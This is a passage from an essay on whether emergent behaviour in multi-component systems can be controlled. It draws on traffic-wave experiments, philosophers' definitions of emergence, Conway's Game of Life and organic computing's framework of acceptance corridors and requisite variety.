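# Whether emergence can be controlled without destroying it

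## What it would mean to control emergence

Emergence occurs when interacting parts produce a pattern or property that no single part has and that is not written into the parts' rules. Bird flocks, ant trails and traffic jams are common examples. Engineers who build robots, traffic systems and software from many parts want to use such patterns, but they also want a guarantee that the result stays acceptable. Critics argue that these goals conflict because a pattern that somebody controls was never emergent.

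Traffic jams are a convenient case because researchers can create them on demand. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, placed 21 cars at equal distances on a flat single-lane ring, 260 metres around. They told the drivers to behave as if in rush hour, following the car ahead without passing or tailgating it, and catching up if a gap opened. The ring had no junctions or narrow sections, but a stop-and-go wave had formed 79 seconds after the start. Above a certain density of cars, small disturbances grow. One driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes a little more, and the slow patch moves backwards through the line while the cars move forwards. The instruction to close gaps probably helped the wave along (the researchers gave it so that no driver would smooth the traffic on purpose), but nobody told the drivers to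 make a wave. Such waves also form in everyday traffic. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from a 4.2-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 276 cameras record them.

Each car with its driver is a *component* of this system. The *micro level* covers what each component does and the rule it follows. The *macro level* covers the collective and its overall pattern, which here is the wave. No car is a wave, and no driver follows a rule about waves, so the wave is emergent in the sense just given. Some writers call a pattern emergent only if nobody could have predicted it, but the looser definition is enough to state the problem.

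Such a pattern comes about through *self-organization*, in which the components form or change the structure of the whole through their own interactions, without step-by-step direction. In *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues (2020) trace the modern term to W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, who wrote of "self-organizing systems" in 1947. They use the term when an observer sees a pattern that no central authority, inside or outside the system, has imposed.

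Whether a system is becoming more orderly can depend on which of its properties one measures. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen take a simulated swarm whose members start out scattered and at rest. As the members gather, their positions become more alike but their velocities become less alike. They conclude that self-organization is a way of describing systems rather than a class of systems. Anyone who wants to control the swarm similarly has to choose which property to control, because gathering the members in one place does not determine how fast they move.

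*Control*, as engineers mostly use the word, is influence that keeps a chosen quantity at a value or within a range. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, write the general problem as

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), u(t)),$$

where $x$ is the state of the system (here the position and speed of every car), $u$ is whatever the controller can set (here the acceleration of one car), and $f$ describes how the state changes. In *feedback control* the setting depends on the current state, $u(t) = g(x(t))$: the controller measures the result and corrects it. *Feedforward control* sets conditions in advance and does not measure the result.

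Stern and colleagues used feedback. After 126 seconds of the run, a computer took over the accelerator and brake of one of the 21 cars. It held a set speed when the gap ahead was safe and drove more slowly when it was not. The researchers raised the set speed in steps, and at 7.5 metres per second the wave had almost disappeared. The standard deviation of speed across all the cars had fallen from 3.31 to 0.64 metres per second, and hard braking had fallen from 8.58 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre. The wave returned when a human driver took back control.

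Signs on a metro platform are an example of feedforward control, because they influence passengers' behavior without sensing or correcting it. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gershenson, 2019) describes signs installed in December 2016 in a Mexico City metro station where passengers had been pushing into trains before others could get out. The signs marked roughly where the doors would stop, with a request to leave that space free.

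### The paradox

The case against controlled emergence fits into three lines:

1. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody has specified.
2. Control brings about behaviour that somebody has specified.
3. Therefore no behaviour is both controlled and emergent, and "controlled emergence" is a contradiction in terms.

People who work on such systems have noticed this difficulty. In *Guided self-organization*, Ay, Der and Prokopenko (2011) acknowledge that the name of their field sounds almost "self-contradictory or paradoxical", because the usual definition of self-organization excludes outside guidance. In *Emergent Control*, Dittrich and Kreyssig (2011) find the same paradox whenever the user of a technical system wants to stay in control of it but also needs it to organize itself.

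The argument is valid only if "specified" applies to the same thing in both premises, and it need not. On the ring, the researchers specified the speed of one car, but not where the other twenty would be at any moment or how hard each driver would brake. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the researchers intended a collective outcome, smooth flow, and got it. But premise 1 contains a second ambiguity. "Nobody has specified it" can mean that no rule of the components states the pattern, or that no person planned it. The definition of emergence given above concerns only the rules, so a pattern can be emergent even if an engineer chose the rules to produce it, as long as the rules do not state it. If planning alone disqualified a pattern, a flock in a computer simulation would be emergent the first time the programmer ran it but not when she ran it again to get a flock, which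 seems odd.

### What "control" can mean

If control means dictating every state of every component, Premise 2 is true and the contradiction is real, because nothing is left for interaction to settle. But hardly anyone could control a large collective this way. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Gershenson cites on this point, holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the system it controls. If each of the 21 cars in the ring had only ten distinguishable speeds, there would be $10^{21}$ combinations of speeds.

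Control can also mean holding one quantity and leaving the rest alone. The computer-driven car held its speed, but the researchers could not choose just any speed. When they raised the set speed from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, the car became faster on average than the traffic around it, had to slow down for the car ahead, and the wave came back. When they lowered the speed again, the wave faded. So the controller could hold only a speed that the other drivers could keep up with at that density. In another run, with 22 cars, Stern and colleagues set no target speed. The computer averaged the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and adjusted the car's speed towards that average. The spread of speeds fell by 54.7 per cent, though the flow of cars past a point dropped slightly.

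A third thing people mean by control is forbidding some states and permitting all others. The car that Hayat and colleagues sent onto Interstate 24 in November 2022 had a limit of this kind built in. At each moment its computer worked out the highest speed from which the car could still avoid a collision if the car ahead braked to a standstill as hard as it could:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{2\,|a_{\min}|\left(h - s_0 + \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,|a_{l,\min}|}\right)}.$$

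Here $h$ is the gap to the car ahead, $s_0$ a reserve distance, $v_{\text{lead}}$ the speed of the car ahead, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{l,\min}$ the hardest braking the two cars can do. The bracket is the distance available for stopping, which is the gap minus the reserve plus the distance the car ahead would still cover while braking. The formula rules out every speed above $v_{\text{safe}}$ and leaves open which lower speed the car takes. The guarantee holds only if the car starts at a safe speed and nobody cuts in dangerously.

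*Generating functionals for guided self-organization* (2013) mentions the general version of this idea, which is to guide a system by confining it to one region of its possible states. Complexity Digest's *Guided Self-Organisation 2020 Edinburgh* (2020), a workshop notice, uses the term "constraint" for this and reserves "control" for the precise steering of outcomes. This resolves the paradox by definition, but under either term, ruling out some states does not specify which of the remaining ones will occur.

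Ay and colleagues propose to amend the definition so that a system still organizes itself if outside influence changes only the environment of its components and leaves their decision-making as it was. In their example, ants lay a trail between nest and food, each following local scent, and an experimenter adds another source of the trail scent. The ants now make different paths, but the way each ant decides hasn't changed. The proposal fits the metro signs well. As a general test it is too permissive, because how much the components can still decide matters at least as much as whether the influence acts on them or on their environment. An experimenter could also wall the ants into a passage one ant wide, which would completely determine their path without altering their nervous systems.

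### What control might destroy

People who fear that control destroys emergence may be afraid of losing any of three things. The first is the *pattern*, the collective order. The second is *local choice*, the components' freedom to act on what they find around them. The third is *novelty*, the system's capacity to produce outcomes that nobody listed in advance. These are easy to confuse because an undisturbed flock or crowd usually has all three.

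On the ring, the wave disappeared while the drivers continued to make their own local choices. Twenty drivers had the same instructions throughout. The researchers had told them that one car would switch between human and computer control and that they should not try to guess which was in control. They braked less because they had less reason to. The wave returned as soon as computer control ended, which is good evidence that their way of driving had not changed.

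For the reverse case, suppose a computer drove all 21 cars and made each repeat, second by second, the movements it had made while the wave was running. The same wave would appear, but no car would be responding to any other. If one stalled, the next would run into it. Local choice would be gone, and emergence would be gone too, because the rules would now specify the whole wave. A pattern that survives control is therefore weak evidence that emergence has survived.

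Novelty is harder to test, and the ring is a poor place to look for it. The runs lasted seven to ten minutes, and the cars stayed in the same order because nobody could pass. The drivers chose their speeds and a wave formed, but little else could happen. More could happen on the metro platform, where Gershenson and his colleagues had asked passengers to keep a space clear. The passengers began to queue, which nobody had suggested or expected, and some of the queues went up the stairs. In this case, control led to a novel outcome. The signs later went up in other busy stations, and by then a queue was no surprise. Novelty depends on what people have already thought of, so no single outcome stays novel for long, but control could take away the capacity to produce further novel outcomes. The queues were a pleasant surprise, though they don't show that the next surprise would be pleasant.

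### Producing order and suppressing it

Engineers use the phrase "controlled emergence" for two different aims. It appeared in the title of a 2006 seminar on organic computing, a research programme that began in Germany and studies technical systems that organize themselves within limits set by people. Bellman, Hofmann and colleagues, in *06031 Executive Summary*, want such systems to configure, heal and protect themselves, so their aim is to produce wanted order. Gershenson's traffic lights are an example. Each light gives preference to the street with more demand. Cars held at a red light gather into groups, and a large enough group can request a green light before it reaches the next crossing. Nobody schedules the groups, and in simulations with up to ten thousand crossings they made the lights easier to coordinate.

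Other engineers want to suppress order that nobody intended. Bellman, Landauer and Nelson, in *Systems Engineering for Organic Computing*, observe that "emergence" usually refers to a surprise in a complex system, often an unpleasant one. Scheidler, Merkle and Middendorf say that controlling unwanted emergent effects is an important problem that researchers have done little work on.

The full paradox arises only when someone tries to produce order. Suppressing a wave succeeds when there is no wave, so no pattern remains that would have to be both controlled and emergent. Suppression may still take away the components' local choice, as ordering every car off the road to end a jam would, but that is an objection to the means. Someone who produces order wants the same pattern to come from the components and to come reliably, and the critic says it cannot do both.

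Some interventions are of both kinds. Removing the wave from the ring also produces smooth flow, which could be attributed to the drivers or to the controlled car. In the equations of Hayat and colleagues, traffic in which every car has the same constant speed is an equilibrium, so the drivers' ordinary habits would sustain it without control if nothing disturbed it. In dense traffic the equilibrium is unstable, so the same habits also amplify any departure from it, and the controlled car has to keep damping the departures. On Interstate 24, where drivers could change between four lanes, one controlled car damped them only partly. The variance of speed over the 1.4 kilometres behind it was half of what it was in front, but the effect was strongest in the first few hundred metres, and the oscillations had begun again about 600 metres back.

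## The argument that emergence is unpredictable and so cannot be controlled

The stop-and-go wave on the ring counted as emergent because no car has it and no driver follows a rule about it. Stricter definitions also require that nobody could have predicted the pattern from the parts, which gives the critic a better argument. Controlling something means choosing an action for the sake of its result, and nobody can do that if the result can't be known until it happens. On this argument, anything emergent in the strict sense is beyond control, and traffic waves are a poor counterexample because engineers already have equations for them.

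Whether this argument works depends on what "unpredictable" means. The writers who made unpredictability part of the definition of emergence did not all mean the same thing by it.

### What nobody can deduce, and what nobody can shortcut

C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, set the strictest standard. He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. A clock has no such properties, because someone who has never seen one can work out how it will run from its construction and the general laws of mechanics. But as far as Broad knew, a chemist could learn everything about silver, chlorine and their other compounds and still have to examine a sample of silver chloride to find out what it is like. He thought that silver and chlorine combined in that way always have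 the same properties, so the properties are not a matter of chance.

Broad wanted to rule out poor arithmetic as the reason a prediction fails, so he imagined a "mathematical archangel" who calculates perfectly and sees atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemical properties are emergent, even the archangel cannot predict the properties of silver chloride. If they are not, he can deduce the structure of ammonia and the changes it causes in a human nose, but not what it smells like.

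This is the strongest kind of unpredictability in the debate, yet Broad rejected the critic's conclusion. He held that once someone has discovered a law connecting the parts with an emergent property, it is as good as any other law, and people can use it to make predictions and gain "practical control over external objects". The discoverer only has to wait for a first instance. A chemist who has studied one sample of silver chloride can make more and know what she will get. On Broad's view, then, only the first instance of an emergent property is beyond control, though that could matter a great deal if the first instance is a disaster.

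Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defined a weaker kind of emergence. A state of the whole is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rule that the parts follow and the conditions outside the system, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule to every part, step by step, until the moment in question. If a bacterium and all its descendants divide once an hour and none dies, one can calculate that there are $2^n$ of them after $n$ hours without working through the hours in between. Weakly emergent states have no such shortcut, so predicting further ahead takes more work. Bedau insists that this has nothing to do with human limitations, since even a superhumanly fast calculator would have to go through the same steps. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, some philosophers reply that a notion defined by what one can derive must be about knowledge. This dispute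 hardly matters for control, because an engineer without a shortcut has to simulate the system either way.

Bedau, unlike Broad, accepts that weakly emergent states are predictable in principle. Anyone with the rule and the starting state can find them by running the simulation. If the system is open to its surroundings, however, the simulation must also include every accidental disturbance from outside, and nobody knows those in advance.

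### The Game of Life

Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. All the cells change together in steps, following rules that involve no chance. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies.

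Some starting patterns are easy to follow. A block of two cells by two never changes. A *glider*, made of five living cells, passes through four shapes in four steps and ends up one cell further along the diagonal, so it moves across the grid for ever. The *R-pentomino* also has five living cells, joined edge to edge in a shape rather like a letter r, but it grows irregularly, scattering debris and producing gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the number of living cells will increase for ever is to run the pattern. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and what remains, apart from the gliders that have moved away, just fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau concedes that he has no proof that a shortcut is impossible here, only the evidence that nobody has found one.

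For Life in general, there is a proof that no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. A *glider gun* is a pattern that emits a new glider at regular intervals, and an *eater* is a pattern that destroys gliders that run into it. Conway showed that guns and eaters can work together as logic gates, and that one can connect the gates into a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. One can therefore translate any program and its input into a pattern that settles down if and only if the program stops. A procedure that could tell whether every pattern settles down could then also tell whether every program stops. This is the *halting problem*, and Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can solve it for every program and every input.

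The strongest evidence for this argument is Conway's Game of Life. Its rule fits into two sentences and nothing outside disturbs the grid, but no general method can determine what will become of a pattern in the long run. Prediction is also difficult in practice. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) found that models he derived from the rule for single cells failed to predict properties of the whole grid. Simple models of the grid's averages succeeded, but only after he had fitted them to data from simulations.

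People have designed many patterns on the same grid without changing the rule. They can even use one pattern to restrain another. A glider gun on its own makes the number of living cells grow without limit, but a suitable eater placed in the path of the gliders stops the growth.

A critic can reply that these are exactly the patterns that can be predicted. The gun returns to its original shape at the end of each cycle, so anyone who has followed one cycle can predict all the later ones. On this view, its endless growth is barely emergent by Bedau's definition, and the designers controlled only behavior that was no longer emergent. I think this objection is fair for the gun.

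It does not cover the universal machine. The machine's designer places every gun and eater, knows what each gate does with each signal, and chooses the program. There is no general method for determining whether such programs will stop, so the designer can specify every cell and still have no assured way to find out whether the machine will stop. The designer can still control some of its long-run behavior. If the program contains no instruction to write the digit 7, the machine will never write a 7, whether or not it stops.

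### From "unpredictable" to "uncontrollable"

Broad denies that emergence prevents control, and Bedau does not raise the question. Jochen Fromm, a computer scientist at Kassel University, comes closer to the critic's view. His 2005 paper *Ten Questions about Emergence* calls emergence "inherently unpredictable" and systems with emergent properties "therefore hard to control". But Fromm does not call control impossible. He writes that a method for engineering self-organizing systems would make them controllable by definition, since otherwise it would not deserve the name. This definition specifies what such a method would have to achieve, but does not show that one exists. Fromm looked at several existing methods for building software out of agents and found none satisfactory. Most required the designer to fix the organization beforehand, so the agents could do little to organize themselves.

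His own suggestion is to work in a loop. The designer starts from the wanted pattern, guesses which local rules might produce it, simulates them, compares the result with the pattern and revises the rules. The designer can do this even if the pattern can be predicted "only by simulation", provided that the simulation runs faster than the real system or before anyone builds it. The difficulty is outside disturbances. An isolated Life grid has none, so it can be simulated exactly, but a simulation of a crowd leaves out whatever outside events affect the real crowd on the day.

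A controller that measures the result can cope with some of those disturbances without forecasting them. The computer-driven car on the ring did not predict which driver would brake next. Its designers needed to know only that a steady, suitably low speed would damp the waves. Feedback therefore requires only a short, rough prediction of which way the system will move when pushed, instead of a long and exact one. It still fails if the correction comes too late or the damage is permanent, as when a controller detects a collision only after it has happened.

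Bedau's paper describes an experiment that bears on this, although he used it for another purpose. Norman Packard had devised a model in which simulated creatures search for food, and their genes determine how they react to what they sense. In a later version, each creature also has a gene for its own mutation rate. Nobody can derive how these rates will evolve without simulating it. Over many runs, however, natural selection tended to push them down to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Bedau's explanation was that such rates are high enough to produce new behaviour but low enough to preserve behaviour that works. If so, creatures that lost the behaviour their ancestors had evolved should need more mutation for a while. At step 333,333 of one run, the experimenters scrambled the behavioural genes of every living creature. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again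 once the population had recovered.

The experimenters had moved a weakly emergent quantity in the direction they expected, without being able to calculate its value at any given step. This control was crude, since it wrecked the creatures' ability to find food, but it is enough to show that unpredictability doesn't rule out control. They relied on a macro-level regularity they had learned by watching, much as Broad's chemist learns about silver chloride and Schmickl fits his averages.

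The proof about Life also has limited scope. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, points out that the halting problem rules out a single procedure for all cases, but not several procedures that each handle a broad class of cases. A designer can choose a system from a class that she can handle, although no general checker can certify every design.

Tabatabaei Ghomi's other point concerns precision. The lack of a shortcut rules out only predictions of the most exact kind, and people seldom need those. The R-pentomino illustrates this well. A dead cell needs living neighbours to come alive, so a pattern can spread by at most one cell in each direction per step. The R-pentomino starts inside a square of three by three cells. After $n$ steps, every living cell must therefore lie inside a square with sides of

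$$3 + 2n$$

cells, which is 2,209 cells at step 1,103. Nobody has to run anything to know this. The bound is very loose compared with the 51 by 109 cells of the actual remains, but it is certain, and it holds for the escaped gliders too. A system can be unpredictable in one respect and bounded in another, as chaotic systems also are when their course stays within a known region. If control means keeping a system within bounds, the critic has to show that the bounds are unknowable, and the R-pentomino's unpredictable history does not show that.

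### Unpredictable on the basis of what?

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim thought that the word "unpredictable", as critics use it, was incomplete. Their *Reply to David L. Miller's Comments* (1948) compares "Event E is unpredictable" with "Straight line l is parallel". A line is parallel to some other line, and an event is unpredictable from some body of information. Astronomers can predict a lunar eclipse from the laws of celestial mechanics, some optics, and the positions and speeds of the bodies involved at one time, but not from the laws alone. Hempel and Oppenheim held that "emergent" is relative in a similar way.

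Chemistry supports them against Broad. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict an unknown one, along with properties of several of its compounds, without having a sample. A chemist discovered the element in 1886 and named it germanium. With a better theory, chemists could predict what they could not predict before.

The critic's argument depends on leaving out what emergence is unpredictable from. A pattern may be unpredictable from the rules of its components, but a controller usually has more information than the rules, such as measurements of the present state and records of earlier runs. Predicting something also doesn't mean being able to control it, since astronomers can predict an eclipse to the minute but have no control over it.

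The critic could reply that if emergence is relative to what people know, then engineers who learn enough to control a pattern make it less emergent, so control does destroy emergence. This is true in a sense, but the pattern itself need not change. A flock, for example, flies the same way after somebody finds the equations for it.

### Surprise as a test

*Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) proposes a test of emergence for researchers who build lifelike systems in computers and robots. A designer describes the local interactions of the parts in one language, and an observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in another. The behaviour is emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

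Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. When it lands on a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left, and when it lands on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves it builds a "highway", a repeating strip that continues indefinitely. A robot that seeks walls and avoids obstacles fails the test, because anyone who knows about those two behaviors can see that it will follow walls. Simulated flocking passed in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues suggest that it may no longer pass, because wide use in computer graphics has made it familiar. The simulated birds still steer by the same three rules, so if control removes emergence in this sense, it does so by changing what the observer knows.

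Two of the test's inventors, Ronald and Sipper, later asked what it implies for engineering in *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001). They imagine a mail cart that follows painted lines through an office. Its buyer wants "unsurprise", and the engineer can supply it because she understands how the track determines the route. They then imagine a rubbish-collecting robot whose behaviour the engineer has evolved by simulated selection instead of programming it directly. It picks up 72 per cent of the items on the floor, and she cannot fully explain how. They call this "unsurprising surprise", which stays within well-defined bounds, and compare it to planning one's own surprise party. "Surprising surprise" takes everyone utterly aback.

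Both machines are inventions, so the 72 per cent is only illustrative. But the example usefully separates understanding from control, because the engineer can tell her client what the robot will achieve but not why. Her confidence comes from tests, so Ronald and Sipper want extremely rigorous testing for any product with emergent behaviour.

Ronald and Sipper's earlier *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* describes an imaginary face scanner that recognizes 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but 2.3 per cent on its first day at city hall, where the lighting is different. The engineer can identify the lighting as the cause, but she cannot trace the failure through the scanner's neural network and can only retrain it on site. A bound found by testing is reliable only under conditions like those of the tests. The bound on the R-pentomino is more reliable because it follows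 from the rule and holds at every step.

### If emergence has to be new

A critic can define emergence by novelty instead of unpredictability, and there is good precedent for this. In *Lecture I. Emergence*, C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the two writers from whom Broad took the word "emergent", stressed the arrival of something "genuinely new" in the course of evolution. Fromm doubts that the definition needs novelty or surprise, and researchers in organic computing have redefined emergence in measurable terms. But the critic can refuse to follow them and reply that they are talking about something else.

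Part of the original argument holds under this definition. Nobody can order a particular outcome that nobody has thought of, because ordering it requires thinking of it. Control can still lead to such an outcome, as when the signs on the Mexico City platform led passengers to queue.

The critic's more troublesome point is that guaranteeing a system will stay within a bound does not, by itself, guarantee that every outcome inside the bound will be acceptable. A bound can exclude outcomes that nobody has imagined, as a limit on the size of a pattern excludes every larger pattern. But whoever chooses the bound does so with some harm in mind, and new outcomes inside it may be harmful in ways that person did not consider.

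If a critic insists on surprising surprise, emergence does conflict with engineering. Ronald and Sipper write that such surprises in engineering are almost always nasty, and they associate the welcome kind with the attempt to create new forms of life. An engineer who sets bounds to prevent these surprises deliberately gives up some novelty, and how much depends on the bound. A universal machine that may never write a 7 can still compute everything it could before by using other digits. But a ten-by-ten Life grid has only $2^{100}$ possible states, so every pattern on it must eventually repeat, and no universal machine can fit on it.

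## Organic computing's answer: free components within a set of acceptable states

A system that is unpredictable in detail may still stay within bounds, so organic computing proposes that engineers choose the bounds and leave the detail to the components. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, trace the name to a workshop of German computer engineers in November 2002. Müller-Schloer, von der Malsburg and Würtz (2004), in *Organic Computing*, defined an organic computer as a self-organizing system that adapts to the needs of its surroundings. They expected such machines to behave more like intelligent assistants than rigid order-takers, and to take less effort to design because nobody would have to program every variant in advance.

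Organic computing calls its aim "controlled self-organisation". Schmeck (2008), in *Organic Computing*, admits that this sounds like a contradiction, because engineers have traditionally treated a system as either controlled or self-organised. IBM's autonomic computing, a related programme for managing servers, takes people out of the control loop. Schmeck wants to keep them in it, so he has to explain how one system can be both controlled and self-organised.

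### Joining top-down and bottom-up design

In *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, Richter (2009) describes conventional design as a top-down process in which the developer starts with a specification of the whole and refines it step by step until it can run a machine. This assumes that the developer can in principle predict every state the system may reach. Emergence works from the bottom up. The designer fixes only what each component can do, and the behaviour of the whole follows from the components' interactions. Designers who start at the top have trouble finding local rules that would produce the whole they want, while those who start at the bottom often can't tell what the local rules will add up to. Richter doesn't think the bottom-up approach is enough by itself, since nobody expects screws, metal parts and electronics to assemble themselves into a car.

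Organic computing joins the two directions by adding a layer called an *observer/controller*. The observer collects raw data from the components, such as their positions, and computes a few figures that describe the whole, including a forecast. The controller compares these figures with goals people have set. If the system does not meet them, the controller picks an action from its rules, carries it out, checks the effect and acts again if necessary. It can learn which actions work, and in the fuller version of the design it tests new actions in a simulation first. The components must keep running when somebody switches the layer off, though they may perform less well.

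The last requirement is relevant to the paradox because if the components carry on when the layer stops, at least some of the system's behaviour comes from their own interaction, whereas if they stopped too, that would suggest the layer had been running them. But this is a modest test, since the drivers on the ring would pass it even though the smooth flow ended when computer control did.

How much freedom the components keep also depends on what the controller may do to them. Schmeck lists three types of action. The controller can change the components' environment, for example with a speed limit. It can change their communication, for example by altering which components count as neighbours. Or it can change the components themselves, by updating their software or giving them new local objectives. Ay and colleagues' test requires outside influence to leave the components' decision-making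 unchanged, so it allows the speed limit but not the new software. A controller that rewrote the components' software whenever the system misbehaved might keep it within bounds but would leave the components little local choice.

### A notion of emergence that engineers can measure

The philosophers' definitions of emergence don't give an observer a way to detect it, so they can't help a controller find out whether a jam is forming. Almost nothing a computer does is emergent in Broad's sense, because the states of a program follow from its code and inputs, while a great deal of it probably is emergent in Bedau's. Researchers in organic computing concluded that "weak" and "strong" emergence hardly apply to technical systems and looked for a notion they could measure.

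The replacement is a measure of order. The observer divides the values of some property, such as position, into bins and computes the *entropy*

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of components in bin $j$. Entropy is highest when the components are spread evenly over the bins and zero when they are all in one. Emergence is then the amount by which entropy falls below its maximum. Suppose 100 robots move about a floor with four equal zones. With 25 robots in each zone, the entropy is 2 bits and the emergence is zero. With 70 in one zone and 10 in each of the others, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, so the emergence is about 0.64 bits.

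As with Gershenson and Heylighen's swarm, the result depends on which property the observer measures. It also depends on the choice of bins, which *To Adapt or Not to Adapt* (Tomforde and Goller, 2020) criticizes for adding parameters and a certain bias. For example, if all 100 robots gather in a tight heap exactly where the four zones meet, each zone contains 25 of them, and the measure gives zero emergence despite the obvious heap.

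The critic means something else by emergence, and the entropy measure does not show where the order came from. If a programmer sent each robot to a fixed place in one zone, the entropy would be the same as if the robots had gathered there by following one another. Richter's account of emergence requires that nobody has explicitly programmed the global behaviour into the components and that no central control produces it. The entropy formula tests neither condition. A controller can use it to detect whether a pattern is present, which is often all the controller needs, but it provides no evidence about local choice or novelty.

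So the new notion describes something different from what the philosophers called emergence. I don't think this is a serious fault in an engineering measure, since the philosophers' notions did not show that control was impossible either. But it means that organic computing cannot answer the paradox by measuring emergence and then controlling the measured value, so its answer has to come from what the controller leaves the components free to do.

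### Target, acceptable and recoverable states

Schmeck, in joint work with Christian Müller-Schloer, describes this in terms of sets of states. A *state* $z$ is a list of the system's attributes at one moment. For a road crossing it includes the arrival times and speeds of the cars and the settings of the lights. The user provides evaluation criteria $\eta$, which assign one or more numbers to each state, and acceptance thresholds $\theta$. If the criteria measure error, so that zero is ideal, the two smallest sets are

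$$T = \{z : \eta(z) = 0\}, \qquad A = \{z : \eta(z) \le \theta\}.$$

$T$ is the *target space*, and it lies inside the *acceptance space* $A$. The *survival space* $S$ contains $A$ and every other state from which some control action can bring the system back into $A$. The remaining states form the *dead zone*, from which no control action can do so.

Suppose a city wants cars to wait no more than 20 seconds on average at a crossing, but will accept up to 60. An average of 15 seconds is in the target space, and 45 is acceptable. An average of 90 is unacceptable, but still in the survival space if a longer green phase would clear the queue. If an overturned lorry blocks the crossing, no setting of the lights will help, and the crossing is in the dead zone. If the controller could also send a tow truck, the same state would be in the survival space, so whether a state is "dead" depends on the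 available actions as well as the damage.

The acceptance space is the *corridor* within which the components may arrange themselves freely. Many combinations of green times and queues give an average wait of 45 seconds, and the city has not specified which one it wants. This kind of control forbids some states and permits the rest, so the three-line argument against controlled emergence does not apply.

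In this framework, a disturbance is anything that changes the system's state without the user wanting it. Schmeck classifies systems by how they respond to every disturbance in a given set $D$.

| Property | What happens under every disturbance in $D$ |
|---|---|
| Strongly robust | Target states remain target states, and acceptable states remain acceptable |
| Weakly robust | Acceptable states remain acceptable |
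| Adaptable | An acceptable state may become unacceptable but not dead, and external control can bring the system back |
| Adaptive | As for adaptable, but the system comes back without external control |

If the crowd leaving a football match raises the average wait from 15 seconds to 50, the crossing can still be weakly robust. If the wait rises to 90 seconds and the lights then adjust themselves until it falls below 60, the crossing is adaptive with respect to football crowds. If a traffic engineer has to adjust the lights, the crossing is only adaptable. Schmeck uses *flexibility* for cases where the user changes the goals. If the city lowers the limit from 60 seconds to 40, a crossing with a wait of 45 seconds becomes unacceptable even though the traffic is the same.

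These definitions make a vague promise precise and show its limits. Every property in the table is relative to $D$, so a system that is robust against football crowds may fail in a flood. The definitions also set no time limit for recovery, so a crossing that took a week to recover from each match would still count as adaptive, though the city would probably not accept it. Tomforde and colleagues put more weight on speed. They write that after a disturbance, organic systems return faster than conventional ones to a "corridor" of acceptable performance, though they are not generally faster.

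A corridor of acceptable states can suit the people who set it and still be too wide for the people in the system. Goller (2024) describes a driver who knows from her daily commute that a certain light stays red for about 20 seconds. Today it has been red for over a minute, and she considers driving on because it may be broken. The system is holding traffic back so that an ambulance can reach an accident. The crossing is in a state its operator wants, but the driver can't tell this from the light. Goller's remedy is for the system to explain itself. Otherwise, if enough drivers lose patience and ignore the light, their reaction becomes a new disturbance.

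### What a wide corridor saves

Ashby had a similar idea about living things. He used the term *essential variables* for the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as its body temperature. Many other things about the animal can vary as long as these stay in range. Schmeck's criteria serve the same purpose for a machine, but a person chooses them. A machine can also recover after leaving its acceptance space, whereas an animal dies if its essential variables go outside Ashby's limits.

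Ashby's law of requisite variety shows why a corridor makes control easier. In its exact form the law compares the controller's possible responses with the disturbances it has to deal with. Suppose that 1,024 different disturbances can hit a system and that, for any fixed response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. A controller with $R$ responses can at best reduce the number of outcomes to $1{,}024/R$. If *variety* means the logarithm of a number of possibilities, the law is

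$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}.$$

A controller therefore needs at least 1,024 responses (10 bits) if the user insists on one exact outcome, but may need only 16 (4 bits) if the user accepts any of 64 outcomes (6 bits). Sixteen is a minimum, since sixteen badly chosen responses would not be enough.

The controller needs 6 fewer bits because the user has agreed to leave those 6 bits to the components. The best argument for the corridor is that a controller too simple to determine the exact outcome may still be able to keep it acceptable. As the user narrows the corridor, the controller needs more responses and the components determine less. If the corridor were only one state wide, the controller would again have to determine the exact outcome, and the original paradox would return.

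People may not have a wide enough variety of responses to keep a large system within even a wide corridor. Bellman and colleagues argue that nobody can monitor and control a massive number of processors, sensors and actuators entirely from outside, so the systems will have to do some of this themselves. In Ashby's terms, some of the variety has to come from inside the system.

### How much the user decides

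Schmeck proposes a number for how much of the control comes from inside. Let $V_i$ be the logarithm of the number of configurations that the components can take, and $V_e$ the logarithm of the number of configurations that the user can choose from outside. The *degree of autonomy* is

$$\alpha = \frac{V_i - V_e}{V_i}.$$

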